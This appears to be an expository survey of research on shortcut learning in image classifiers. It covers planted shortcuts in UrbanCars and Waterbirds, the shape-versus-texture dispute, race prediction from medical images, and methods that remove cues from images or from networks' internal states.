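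Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the result to a wider class of data. Their proof requires that:

- the cues are independent of each other once the class is known;
- a single cut-off separates the classes perfectly, and by a wide enough gap, along exactly one cue;
- the network has one hidden layer of unlimited width, and its training converges under some further technical conditions.

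The trained network then depends only on the simple cue, no matter how many complex cues there are. The proof doesn't cover data with two equally simple cues or data in which every cue is sometimes wrong.

Morwani and colleagues also tested networks on real photographs. They looked for a few directions in the input that determine the output, and found them for Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, and for Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water. When they kept a picture's values along these directions and took everything else from another picture, the output stayed about the same. This is weaker evidence than the theorem that a network relies on a single attribute, because a few directions can carry several attributes, and even one direction can mix colour with background.

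### UrbanCars: two shortcuts at once

Networks trained on more realistic pictures have used two planted shortcuts together. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues introduced UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures that each show a car in the centre, a background and a second object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the second object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the type of car in 95 percent of the training pictures.

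The two shortcuts match the label independently of each other, so both are right in 90.25 percent of the pictures, only one is wrong in 9.5 percent, and both are wrong in 0.25 percent. Both are therefore wrong in only about 20 of Li and colleagues' 8,000 training pictures.

They measured overall accuracy on pictures with this usual mix, then how far accuracy dropped when the background, the object or both pointed to the wrong class. The table compares standard training with several methods meant to reduce reliance on the shortcuts. GroupDRO gives more weight to groups of pictures on which the network does badly, but it requires shortcut labels to define the groups.

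| Training method | Usual mix | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Under standard training, the two separate drops add up to 26.5 points, but the joint drop is 69.2. A threshold rule would produce this pattern if the car, the background and the object each added evidence for a class. The car and one correct shortcut would usually outweigh the other shortcut, but two wrong shortcuts would usually outweigh the car. The averages rule out a network that uses only one of the shortcuts, but they can't establish that the network follows the threshold rule on each picture.

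The second and third rows show the Whac-A-Mole effect. With background labels, GroupDRO reduced the drop for misleading backgrounds but more than doubled the drop for misleading objects. With object labels, the reverse happened. Three other methods that use shortcut labels showed the same pattern.

Methods that try to infer the shortcuts from an early stage of training also failed, because the network learns them at different times. After one pass through the data, its answers matched the background in 82.6 percent of test pictures and the object in 60.6 percent. After two passes, both figures were about 71 percent. A method that inspects the network after the first pass therefore mainly finds the background shortcut.

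Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on pictures edited in different ways, such as by swapping backgrounds. Another classifier sets each layer's weight. The method greatly reduced all three drops, but a developer has to know in advance which kinds of shortcut to edit.

They also found several shortcuts in ordinary photographs. Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test pictures lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. Changes in texture and background also lowered accuracy. These results show that the network uses several cues across the dataset, but they don't show whether it combines them in any single decision.

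The evidence for the Whac-A-Mole effect is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. For example, training on pictures with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference comes from three pictures.

### When fixing one shortcut exposes another

Alavi explains the Whac-A-Mole effect with the additive model described earlier. A shortcut is "covered" if the training pictures have been edited so that it no longer predicts the label. The theory makes these assumptions:

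- Each attribute points to the correct class with a fixed probability, independently of the others once the class is known.
- The classifier is linear and has unlimited training data.
- Every training picture is edited, and the edits make all covered shortcuts random without changing anything else.

If an attribute is right with probability ρ, its strength is log(ρ / (1 − ρ)). Let c be the strength of the attribute that defines the class. The margin of a picture in which this attribute is right is then

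margin = c + strengths of uncovered shortcuts that are right − strengths of uncovered shortcuts that are wrong.

The classifier is correct if the margin is above 0. Alavi proves that the same rule holds for noiseless data, with a different measure of strength.

Suppose the car itself points to the correct class with probability 0.90, the background with 0.95 and the object with 0.85. Their strengths are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. These numbers are invented, and they give the following margins:

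| Misleading shortcuts | None covered | Object covered | Background covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.88 | 5.14 | 3.93 |
| Background | 0.99 | −0.75 | 3.93 |
| Object | 3.41 | 5.14 | 0.46 |
| Both | −2.48 | −0.75 | 0.46 |

Covering the object changes the prediction in the second row from correct to incorrect, because the car without the object does not outweigh the background. In general, covering a shortcut that favors the correct class causes a new error exactly when the margin was positive but no larger than that shortcut's strength.

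The lowest margin in each column always rises when another shortcut is covered, in this example from −2.48 to −0.75 or 0.46. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern. GroupDRO with background labels did worse when only the object was misleading, but better when both shortcuts were. A developer may not need to cover every shortcut. In this example, covering the background is enough because the car cue is stronger than the object cue.

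This theory offers another explanation for the Whac-A-Mole effect. Li and colleagues interpret a larger drop in accuracy as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut. In Alavi's calculation with noisy data, the weight on the background is the same before and after the object is covered. The background causes more errors only because less evidence opposes it. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, so an auditor would need to measure how much the background changes the logit before and after the repair.

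Alavi tested the theory on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to distinguish cats from dogs. The pictures had four planted shortcuts (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating), and each predicted the correct label 95 percent of the time. The network used all four. Alavi then predicted its accuracy on pictures with several misleading shortcuts by adding the effects of changing one shortcut at a time in each picture. These predictions explained 99.6 percent of the variation in accuracy across groups of pictures, which is strong evidence that the network combined these shortcuts almost additively.

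When covering a shortcut significantly changed a group's accuracy, the direction of the change matched the theory in 97.6 percent of cases. But the theory predicts no change for groups in which every misleading shortcut is already covered, and their accuracy fell by 8.5 points. The loss came mostly from pictures in which the animal was hard to recognise and the shortcuts had helped the network answer correctly.

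The effect also appeared in bird photographs with a planted background shortcut and a watermark. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with misleading backgrounds from 91.9 to 86.2 percent. However, the assumption that every picture is edited matters, because only 35 percent of the predicted losses occurred in simulations where only half of the training pictures were edited.

### Different networks, different features

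If several cues are equally easy to learn, chance may decide which one a network uses. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) call data "multi-view" if each class has several features that are each enough to recognise it. Their example is a car, which a network can recognise by its wheels, windows or headlights. Most photographs of cars show all of these, but one taken from the front may not show the wheels.

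In their simplest example, each class has two such features. Both appear in 80 percent of the pictures, only the first in 10 percent, and only the second in another 10 percent. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The random starting weights give one feature a small advantage, and the network learns it first.
2. This feature is enough for 90 percent of the pictures. Once the network classifies these with a large margin, they have almost no further influence on its weights.
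3. Too few pictures remain for the network to learn the second feature, so it memorises them individually.

The network reaches 100 percent accuracy on the training pictures and 90 percent on new ones. Another network with different starting weights may learn the other feature. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, therefore covers both features. It recovers the full OR rule that the data allow, in which either feature is enough to identify the class, while each network learns only half of that rule. With more features per class, each network would learn some of them but not all.

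Allen-Zhu and Li show that a network can have room for several features and still not learn them all from ordinary labels. They prove this for a two-layer convolutional network and a large number of classes. Single networks have an error of about 0.5μ, where μ is a small quantity, while an ensemble has an error of at most 0.01μ. They also prove that one network can learn all the features through distillation, in which it is trained to match the ensemble's outputs instead of the labels. These outputs contain more information than the labels. For example, if a car's headlights slightly resemble a cat's eyes, the ensemble gives "cat" a small score, and the new network has to learn the cat's eyes to reproduce that score.

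Their experiments on photographs are consistent with this account. On CIFAR-100, single ResNet-34 networks averaged 71.7 percent accuracy, and an ensemble of ten reached 76.9 percent. Training the ten networks together as one large model gave 68.9 percent, so the ensemble's gain didn't come from size alone. Distilling the ensemble into one network preserved about two fifths of the gain, giving 73.7 percent.

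In another test, new networks were trained on the internal features of an existing one. Giving each new network only an eighth of the features lowered its accuracy from 76.1 to 69.2 percent in one case, but the accuracy of an ensemble fell only from 79.6 to 78.2 percent. Different subsets of the features evidently contain overlapping information about the class.

None of these tests identifies the features. Allen-Zhu and Li show heat maps in which separately trained networks highlight different parts of cars, but heat maps can be unreliable, as the tests with planted rules showed. A more direct test would remove the wheels or headlights from the same pictures and compare how each network's predictions change. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) describes the multi-view account as a possible explanation for why distillation works.

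### More data can change the cue

The number of training pictures also affects which cue a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A description has two parts, the rule itself and the information needed to correct its predictions. For N training pictures, the expected length is

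total cost = L + N × e,

where L is the cost of the rule in bits and e is the average cost per picture of the labels it fails to predict. A simple shortcut has a low L, and a more accurate but complex rule has a low e. The complex rule becomes cheaper when N exceeds

N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (e_simple − e_complex).

For example, suppose a colour rule needs 200 bits plus 0.30 bits per picture, and a shape rule needs 3,200 bits plus 0.05 bits per picture. The switch from colour to shape comes at 3,000 / 0.25 = 12,000 pictures.

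Marty and colleagues tested this with coloured handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was small or large, and could use its shape, its colour or a small pattern at the edge of the picture. They estimated L by training a network on one cue at a time and adding up its excess errors while it learned, so a rule counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples.

Networks relied on colour when trained on little data and switched to shape when trained on more. In a second set of experiments, shape was the simpler cue and the edge pattern was more predictive but harder to learn. More data then shifted the networks from shape towards the pattern. More data can therefore either remove a shortcut or introduce one. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across all the variants.

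The theory predicts a sudden switch from one cue to the other, but the networks changed gradually and used both cues near the switching point. Marty and colleagues point out that their calculation compares only rules that use separate cues. Real tasks often have several partly reliable cues, and the shortest description might combine them.

### How reliable the cue is during training

A cue also has more influence if it is right more often. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, added a texture to each CIFAR-10 photograph and varied how often it matched the object. They then tested on pictures whose texture and object indicated different classes. They trained whole networks in one experiment, and in another trained only a simple classifier on fixed features, mostly from pretrained networks.

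| Texture matches object in training | Fixed features: answer follows object / texture | Whole network: answer follows object / texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% / 4.9% | 30.5% / 6.8% |
| 50% | 50.8% / 18.3% | 15.4% / 55.8% |
| 75% | 44.9% / 29.3% | 8.8% / 74.7% |
| 100% | 11.4% / 85.5% | 0% / 100% |

At the intermediate levels, some answers follow the object and others the texture, so the classifiers have learned something about both. The shift is much faster when the whole network learns from the textured pictures. Lowering the quality of the pictures didn't help when the texture matched every time, and with fixed features only 5.6 percent of answers followed the object.

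The benefit of unreliable textures early in training did not last. Park and colleagues continued training the networks from the first row on pictures with a highly predictive texture. After one pass, 82.7 percent of the answers followed the texture, and after 48 passes all of them did. The texture's reliability in the latest stage of training therefore mattered more than its reliability at the start.

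### One cue or several

These experiments suggest that a network tends to use one cue if that cue is much easier to learn than the others and nearly always right. It tends to use several if they are similarly easy to learn and each is sometimes wrong, because combining them corrects some of the errors. Alavi's cat-and-dog network showed both tendencies, combining four easy shortcuts but learning very little about the animals. Retraining only its final layer on pictures with random shortcuts raised accuracy on the hardest group to 19 percent, compared with about 71 percent when the whole network was retrained.

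Pretraining affects which cues a network relies on. In Alavi's bird experiment, the network was pretrained on ImageNet, and retraining only its final layer raised accuracy on the hardest group from 66.5 to 95.7 percent. The network still represented the birds, even though its decisions had relied partly on the shortcuts. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn, so a network needs less new data to adopt them. Results from networks trained from scratch may therefore overstate how completely pretrained networks ignore complex cues.

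Networks also learn shortcuts for reasons other than simplicity. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites cases in which networks use a shortcut that is no easier to learn than the intended attribute. It also notes that very large networks are more prone to shortcuts because they can memorise the examples that don't fit the shortcut. In Allen-Zhu and Li's account, the same process stops a network from learning a second feature.

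The compression theory seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' result for the noisy simple cue. Their networks had enough data to learn the complex cues alone but never switched to them. A rough calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose a network needs n examples to learn the complex cues and guesses until then, adding 1 bit per example to the description length. Learning the complex cues then adds about n bits. The simple cue is uninformative in one example out of ten, so switching saves only 0.1 bits per example and would shorten the total description only after about 10n examples. If this is correct, the networks should switch when trained on much more data. If the simple cue is always right, switching saves nothing, so no amount of data should make them switch.

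Researchers also disagree about why ensembles work. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the gain to networks that have learned different features. In the slab experiments, ensembles still ignored all the complex cues, because every network had learned the same simple one. Shah and colleagues therefore suspect that ensembles of real networks combine several simple but unreliable cues, such as colour and texture, rather than complex ones such as shape. In both accounts, ensembles help when chance determines which of several similar cues each network learns, but the accounts differ on whether the parts of a car are such cues.

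It is also unclear how much cues compete during training. In Shah and colleagues' data, a simple cue prevented the network from learning the others at all. In Alavi's model for noisy data, each cue gets the weight its own reliability justifies, whatever other cues are available. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, found an intermediate result. They trained networks on photographs with informative backgrounds, watermarks or both. On altered test pictures, networks trained with both did better than those trained with backgrounds alone, but worse than those trained with watermarks alone. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the watermark reduced reliance on the background.

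That conclusion is based on accuracy, which also depends on how strongly the network recognises the object. To measure competition directly, an experimenter could train some networks on pictures with the watermark and others on pictures without it, then change only the background in the same test pictures. If the cues compete, changing the background should affect the logit less in the networks that also learned from the watermark.

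## Removing cues from trained recognition models

When researchers plant cues in the training data, they know which ones a network could have learned. They don't know this for a model trained on ordinary photographs or medical scans, but they can still suppress one candidate cue at a time in the test images and measure how much worse the trained model does. The best-known dispute about such cues is whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture.

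### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues argued that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture, while people go by shape. Their evidence came from the cue-conflict test. A program combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The answer "cat" counts as a shape decision and "elephant" as a texture decision. The score ignores all other answers:

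shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions).

The networks mostly chose the texture, and people mostly chose the shape.

A forced choice favors one cue even if the network uses both. Suppose a network adds 4.0 to the logit of a class for the right shape and 4.2 for the right texture. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" gets 8.2 from the two cues together. In a conflict picture with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant, "cat" gets 4.0 and "elephant" gets 4.2. If all the test pictures are like this one, the shape bias is 0, although the network gives shape almost as much weight as texture.

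The test also can't show how the two cues combine, because each class has only one of its cues in the picture. Under an AND rule, neither class gets a high score, and under an OR rule, both do. Either way, the class with the slightly higher score counts as the model's decision. The two rules could be distinguished from the logits, but the shape bias doesn't include them.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise further objections. The conflict pictures have the texture in the background as well as on the object, so more of the picture supports the texture class. The "texture" also includes colours and pieces of outline, such as parts of chairs in a picture of a boat. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

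### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoid the conflict by weakening one kind of cue and leaving the others as intact as possible:

- For global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces.
- For local shape, they use a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts such as ears or wheels.
- For texture, they apply a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges.
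- For colour, they convert the picture to greyscale.

They tested 12 networks and 20 people on 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, for a fifth of a second, then chose its category from a written list. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, for people and seven of the networks. ViT and DeiT are vision transformers, which divide a photograph into patches and process each patch using information from all the others.

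| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| DeiT | 94 | 73 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP (a vision transformer) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

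Local shape mattered most for every network and for people. The standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy with most texture removed, but only 28 percent with local shape removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias, and that the cue-conflict results may have reflected a reliance on local shape.

The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the difference between 28 and 62 percent comes from training. Modern training includes pictures with patches erased or pasted in from other pictures, so the second network may have become used to broken-up images without relying less on local shape. Burgert and colleagues mention this possibility.

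The comparison between texture and shape also depends on how much of each cue the edits remove. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the bilateral filter left 52 percent of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18 percent of the shape. Part of the gap between 80 and 28 percent could therefore reflect the filter's weaker effect. However, they found similar patterns on other datasets using a blur that left only 35 percent of the texture.

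Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the same edges on unshuffled pictures. With an 8 × 8 grid, the edges alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 54 percent, while shuffling reduced it to 7 percent, so the edges explain only part of the loss.

A bigger problem is that a removal test can miss redundancy. The choice of photographs may have made this more likely, because Burgert and colleagues mostly used those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and these probably contain several good cues for their class.

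Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about what they measured. In the example with weights of 4.0 and 4.2, the network follows texture whenever the two cues conflict. But if no other class scores more than 3, the network can still classify the image correctly when texture is removed, because the other cue contributes 4.0.

### Everyday, medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then compared three kinds of images, using five datasets for each and a ResNet-50 for every dataset. Since the datasets differ in their number of classes, they rescaled the results:

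relative accuracy = (accuracy after suppression − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

With ten classes, for example, a fall from 90 to 50 percent gives (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5.

On everyday photographs, suppressing shape lowered accuracy the most, and suppressing texture or colour had little effect. Colour mattered much more in the medical datasets, which include skin lesions, blood cells and stained tissue, except for a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour. Suppressing texture substantially lowered accuracy on all five sets of aerial and satellite images, and removing colour also lowered it. Burgert and colleagues suggest that repeating patterns define many of the classes in these images, such as fields and residential areas.

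Reliance on cues depends on pretraining as well as subject matter. Satellite networks that started from ImageNet training instead of random weights were somewhat more sensitive to the loss of shape, and in some cases their performance fell by up to 20 percent less when texture or colour was missing.

Reliance on cues also differs between classes within one dataset. On ImageNet, recognition depended more on local shape than on texture for 88 percent of the 1,000 classes. It depended unusually little on local shape for classes such as corn, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls. A statement such as "this network relies on shape" therefore describes an average, and individual classes can differ from it.

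Networks trained from scratch on everyday photographs lost more accuracy than pretrained ones under light shuffling, but in several cases they lost less under heavy shuffling, most clearly on a dataset of flowers. Burgert and colleagues take this to mean that the networks increasingly use texture or colour when shape is badly degraded. But a network that always adds up all three cues would also keep some accuracy without shape. Removing colour from both intact and shuffled images could distinguish the two explanations. If the network adds its cues, removing colour should change the logit by the same amount in both cases. If colour is a fallback, removing it should have a larger effect on the shuffled images.

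### Suppressing two cues together

Burgert and colleagues suppressed cues in pairs, but only on everyday photographs and for networks pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to chance when only colour remained.

Removing a pair of cues leaves only one, so this experiment roughly tests whether the remaining cue is sufficient. Shape often is, texture sometimes is, and colour almost never is. The experiment doesn't establish whether the cues can stand in for each other, because Burgert and colleagues present the results for removing pairs as separate curves and don't compare them with the losses from removing single cues.

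As an invented example, suppose the correct class has an average logit of 8, and removing either texture or colour alone lowers it to 7. If removing both lowers it to 6, the two effects add up, and the interaction is 8 − 7 − 7 + 6 = 0. If removing both lowers it to 3, the interaction is 8 − 7 − 7 + 3 = −3, and each cue partly compensated for the loss of the other when only one was removed.

Researchers could also learn more from the existing experiment by looking at individual photographs. If the network recognises a photograph when only shape is left, and also when only texture is left, that photograph has at least two sufficient sets. Counting such photographs would give a first estimate of how often ImageNet networks follow something like an OR rule. Medical and satellite images would need new experiments, but they may be more interesting because texture and colour both mattered for several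 of those datasets.

### Predictions that survive removal after removal

The ability to predict a patient's race from medical images has proved especially hard to remove. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race from images alone. On data from other sources, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

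They then looked for an explanation, but body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases and breast density each reached 0.61. The networks' ability to predict race also persisted across all the anatomical regions tested and across the whole range from coarse to fine detail, so no single region or level of detail was indispensable.

These checks cover one candidate at a time, so a combination of weak cues could still explain the result. If cues are independent within each group and follow bell curves of equal width, the squares of their Φ⁻¹(AUC) values add up, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. By this rough calculation, body-mass index and disease together would reach an AUC of only about 0.62, and reaching 0.91 would take about 23 independent cues with an AUC of 0.61 each. The known candidates are therefore far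 too weak to explain the result by simple addition, but dozens of small differences spread over the image could.

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), Meister, Zhao and colleagues looked for visual cues correlated with gender in COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs used to train recognition models. They found such cues everywhere, from the average colour of a picture to the pose and position of the people in it, and concluded that removing all of these cues from the datasets is largely infeasible.

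The strongest objection to reading the medical result broadly comes from heart ultrasound. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos, including those from other hospitals. Their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly to other hospitals. The experiments suggested that the networks were predicting race through known confounders, which are other characteristics that differ between the groups in the data. For example, if patients of one group were older on average at the hospital that supplied the training data, a network could predict race from signs of age, but this would fail at a hospital without that age difference.

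This doesn't refute the X-ray results, which held up on data from other hospitals. But that rules out only confounders that differ between hospitals. If two groups differ in age in the same way at every hospital, a network that detects only age will still predict the group at new hospitals.

*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity without images, from vital signs alone.

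### Three explanations for surviving accuracy

A model may still work after a cue is removed because its cues are redundant, which is the usual explanation, or because it depends on an attribute that nobody tested. In an X-ray, this attribute could be a trace of the scanner or of later image processing, which would be present in every region. The removal may also have been incomplete, so that the model still detects what is left of the cue, as with the bilateral filter that leaves half of the texture.

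The three explanations predict different results in further tests:

| Explanation | Removing all the tested cues together | Removing one tested cue more thoroughly |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy among the tested cues | Accuracy collapses | Little change while another cue remains |
| An attribute nobody tested | Accuracy survives | Little change |
| Incomplete removal | Some accuracy survives | Accuracy falls further |

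Real cases can be a mixture. Gichoya and colleagues' finding that no image region is indispensable fits redundancy between regions and a scanner trace equally well. Masking several regions together would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict failure once enough of the image is masked. A better test would compare patients scanned on the same machine with the same settings. If the model's predictions came from the scanner, they should fail in this comparison.

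Incomplete removal can be the hardest problem to rule out, because people judge the edited picture by eye, and a network may detect a colour difference too faint for them to notice. Researchers can check by training a separate classifier to detect the cue in the edited pictures. If the classifier succeeds, the cue is still there, but its failure doesn't prove that the cue is gone, because a different kind of classifier might still detect it.

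### Testing the same model or training a new one

Researchers can test a finished model on the altered pictures or train a new model on them. Only the first experiment tests which cues the finished model uses.

Suppose a bench detector relies only on wood. It fails on pictures without wood, but a new detector trained on those pictures learns to use the beach instead and reaches 90 percent accuracy. The beach is therefore informative enough to find benches, even though the original detector never used it. Shah and colleagues' slab experiments are a real example. Anyone who had only retrained their networks without the simple cue would have wrongly concluded that the original networks used the complex cues as a backup.

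Testing the finished model has the opposite weakness. The altered pictures may look unlike anything in its training data, so accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to the missing cue, such as the artificial edges between shuffled pieces. Hesse and colleagues addressed this for their computer-generated birds by training on altered pictures from the start, but that isn't an option for a model that someone else has already trained.

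The same distinction limits what the race and gender results can show about other models. If a network can learn to predict race from X-rays, the X-rays contain information about race, but a network trained to detect pneumonia from the same X-rays may not use it. To find out, an auditor would have to change that information in the images and see whether the diagnosis changes, which is difficult when nobody knows where the information is.

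### Removing a cue inside the network

Some researchers remove cues from a network's internal states instead of from the picture. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) shows that the depth in the network at which a cue is removed matters a great deal. Wang and Lu studied a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, the composite car pictures with two planted shortcuts. Because both datasets consist of separate image layers, they could replace a background or delete an object without changing the bird or car.

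Their method works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original picture and on a copy without the cue, and save the internal states at each layer.
2. At one layer of the original run, replace the states at the cue's location with the states from the cue-free run.
3. Let the network finish, and measure how much of the cue's effect on the logit has disappeared.
4. Repeat this separately for each layer.

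The result for a layer is

withdrawability = (original logit − logit after replacement) / (original logit − logit without the cue).

For example, suppose the logit is 5.0 with the original background and 2.0 without it. If the replacement at an early layer gives a logit of 2.3, withdrawability is 2.7 / 3.0 = 0.9, so the replacement undoes almost all of the background's effect. If the replacement at a late layer gives 4.7, withdrawability is 0.3 / 3.0 = 0.1.

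Wang and Lu also measured how much of the difference between the two runs remained at the cue's original location. In cases where the difference spread to other locations and the local replacement also stopped working, the spread came first 80 to 89 percent of the time. They call the second change lock-in and define it as a withdrawability of at most 0.2 for three layers in a row. Lock-in occurred in 86 to 93 percent of cases, typically 57 to 66 percent of the way through the network.

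Several controls support the finding. Replacing states at random locations, or swapping a background for another of the same type, did not produce the same pattern. Replacing a larger area around the cue delayed lock-in but did not prevent it. Two ways of choosing the new background gave similar lock-in depths for the same pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

Because of lock-in, blanking out a region in a late layer may leave most of the cue's influence in place, which researchers could mistake for redundancy. The cue's effect is still reversible, since replacing the states at every location would undo it. Lock-in can't explain why accuracy survives edits to the photograph itself, because it concerns cases where the cue stays in the photograph.

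Wang and Lu found that a shortcut can still affect a model's predictions when a check finds almost no trace of it. LEACE, a method that erases a concept from a layer, reduced a simple linear classifier's accuracy at detecting the shortcut from 92.4 to 50.9 percent. Yet the remaining distance from the prediction for the cue-free picture was still 0.28, on a scale where 0 means that the predictions match and 1 means no correction.

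Wang and Lu kept only cues whose removal lowered the logit by at least 0.5, so their analysis also excludes a cue if other cues fully compensate for its removal.

### Correcting one shortcut when there are two

Wang and Lu then trained a small additional network to replace a cue's internal states before lock-in, without a cue-free copy of the picture. They tested it on UrbanCars, which has eight groups formed by the type of car, background and object. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 47.7 percent to 68.1 percent when they corrected only the background, to 65.8 percent when they corrected only the object, and to 80.1 percent when they corrected the background and then the object.

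When Wang and Lu corrected one shortcut, their measure of the other's remaining effect rose by more than 0.05 in 11.8 percent of cases. The average rise was small, from 1.00 to 1.04 or 1.05. They conclude that weakening one shortcut can increase the relative contribution of the other.

The measure makes this conclusion less certain than it sounds. Wang and Lu calculate the object's remaining effect by comparing the corrected prediction with the prediction for a picture that lacks the object but keeps its original background. Correcting the background can therefore change the result even if the network relies on the object as much as before. Suppose the probability of "urban car" is 0.95 for the original picture, 0.85 without the object and 0.70 with the background corrected. By their formula, the object's remaining effect rises from 1.00 to about 1.13. But a purely additive network, in which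 the object adds the same amount to the logit with either background, could also produce these probabilities.

As with the Whac-A-Mole results, a direct test would compare the object's effect on the logit before and after the correction.

### Several shortcut patterns in one dataset

A model may also use different cues in different pictures, which an average over the dataset would hide. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) looks for such differences by comparing three networks. The audited network learned from data in which the label strongly correlates with another attribute, as hair colour might with gender. A reference network learned the same task from roughly balanced data, and a third learned to predict the attribute itself.

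For each picture, Achara and colleagues divide the three networks' heat maps into a grid and rank the regions by importance. They count regions as shortcut evidence where the audited network agrees with the attribute network after subtracting what the reference network can explain. A similar comparison with the reference network gives the evidence for the actual task. Finally, they sort the pictures into eight groups with similar maps.

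The groups differed in who was in the pictures and in how often the network was wrong. Of the ten most typical pictures in one group of face photographs, nine showed men, eight showed people with blond hair, and the network got nine wrong. Across five datasets, the 20% of pictures with the highest predicted risk contained far more than 20% of the errors.

Masking gave weaker evidence that the network used the supposed shortcut regions. Achara and colleagues covered one eighth of each picture. Accuracy usually fell more when they covered the regions with the most task evidence than when they covered random regions. Covering the regions with the most shortcut evidence often left accuracy unchanged or improved it, but had an inconsistent effect on the gap between the best and worst subgroups, which grew on Waterbirds.

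Incomplete removal may explain the Waterbirds result. The shortcut there is the whole background, so covering an eighth of the picture leaves plenty of water or forest visible. Achara and colleagues also caution that masked pictures differ from the training data. Their changes to the networks' internal features worked better, and generally reduced the gap when they both suppressed shortcut regions and amplified task regions.

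Each dataset has only one known attribute, such as gender or background, and the eight groups show where in the picture the evidence for it tends to appear. Two groups could reflect two cues that can replace each other, or two kinds of photograph that each contain only one cue. To find out which, an auditor could take pictures that contain both patterns and cover the regions of each pattern separately, then together.

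## Searching for all the sufficient sets of image regions

Researchers can test whether two cues in a picture can replace each other by searching for every small group of regions that is enough for the model's decision. For example, if a network recognises a goldfinch from its head alone and also from its wing alone, the picture has at least two sufficient sets.

### Beam search on a grid

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, ran such a search on all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They divided each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. The 49 patches have about 563 trillion combinations, so the search tests only the most promising ones:

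1. Rank the patches with a heat map. Start with the w highest-ranked patches, each as a separate candidate. The number w is the width of the beam.
2. Extend every candidate by one patch, trying the 15 highest-ranked patches it doesn't yet contain.
3. Show the network each extended candidate with all other patches hidden, and keep the w candidates with the highest confidence in the original class.
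4. Repeat until the candidates reach 90 percent of the confidence for the full picture, which counts as sufficient.

In the main experiments, Shitole and colleagues blanked out the hidden patches. They also tried replacing them with a blurred version of the photograph, which made somewhat smaller sets sufficient.

For VGGNet, an older convolutional network, about 80 percent of the photographs had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer (ten patches cover a fifth of the image). When Shitole and colleagues chose the patches by heat map alone, ten patches were enough for only about half of the photographs.

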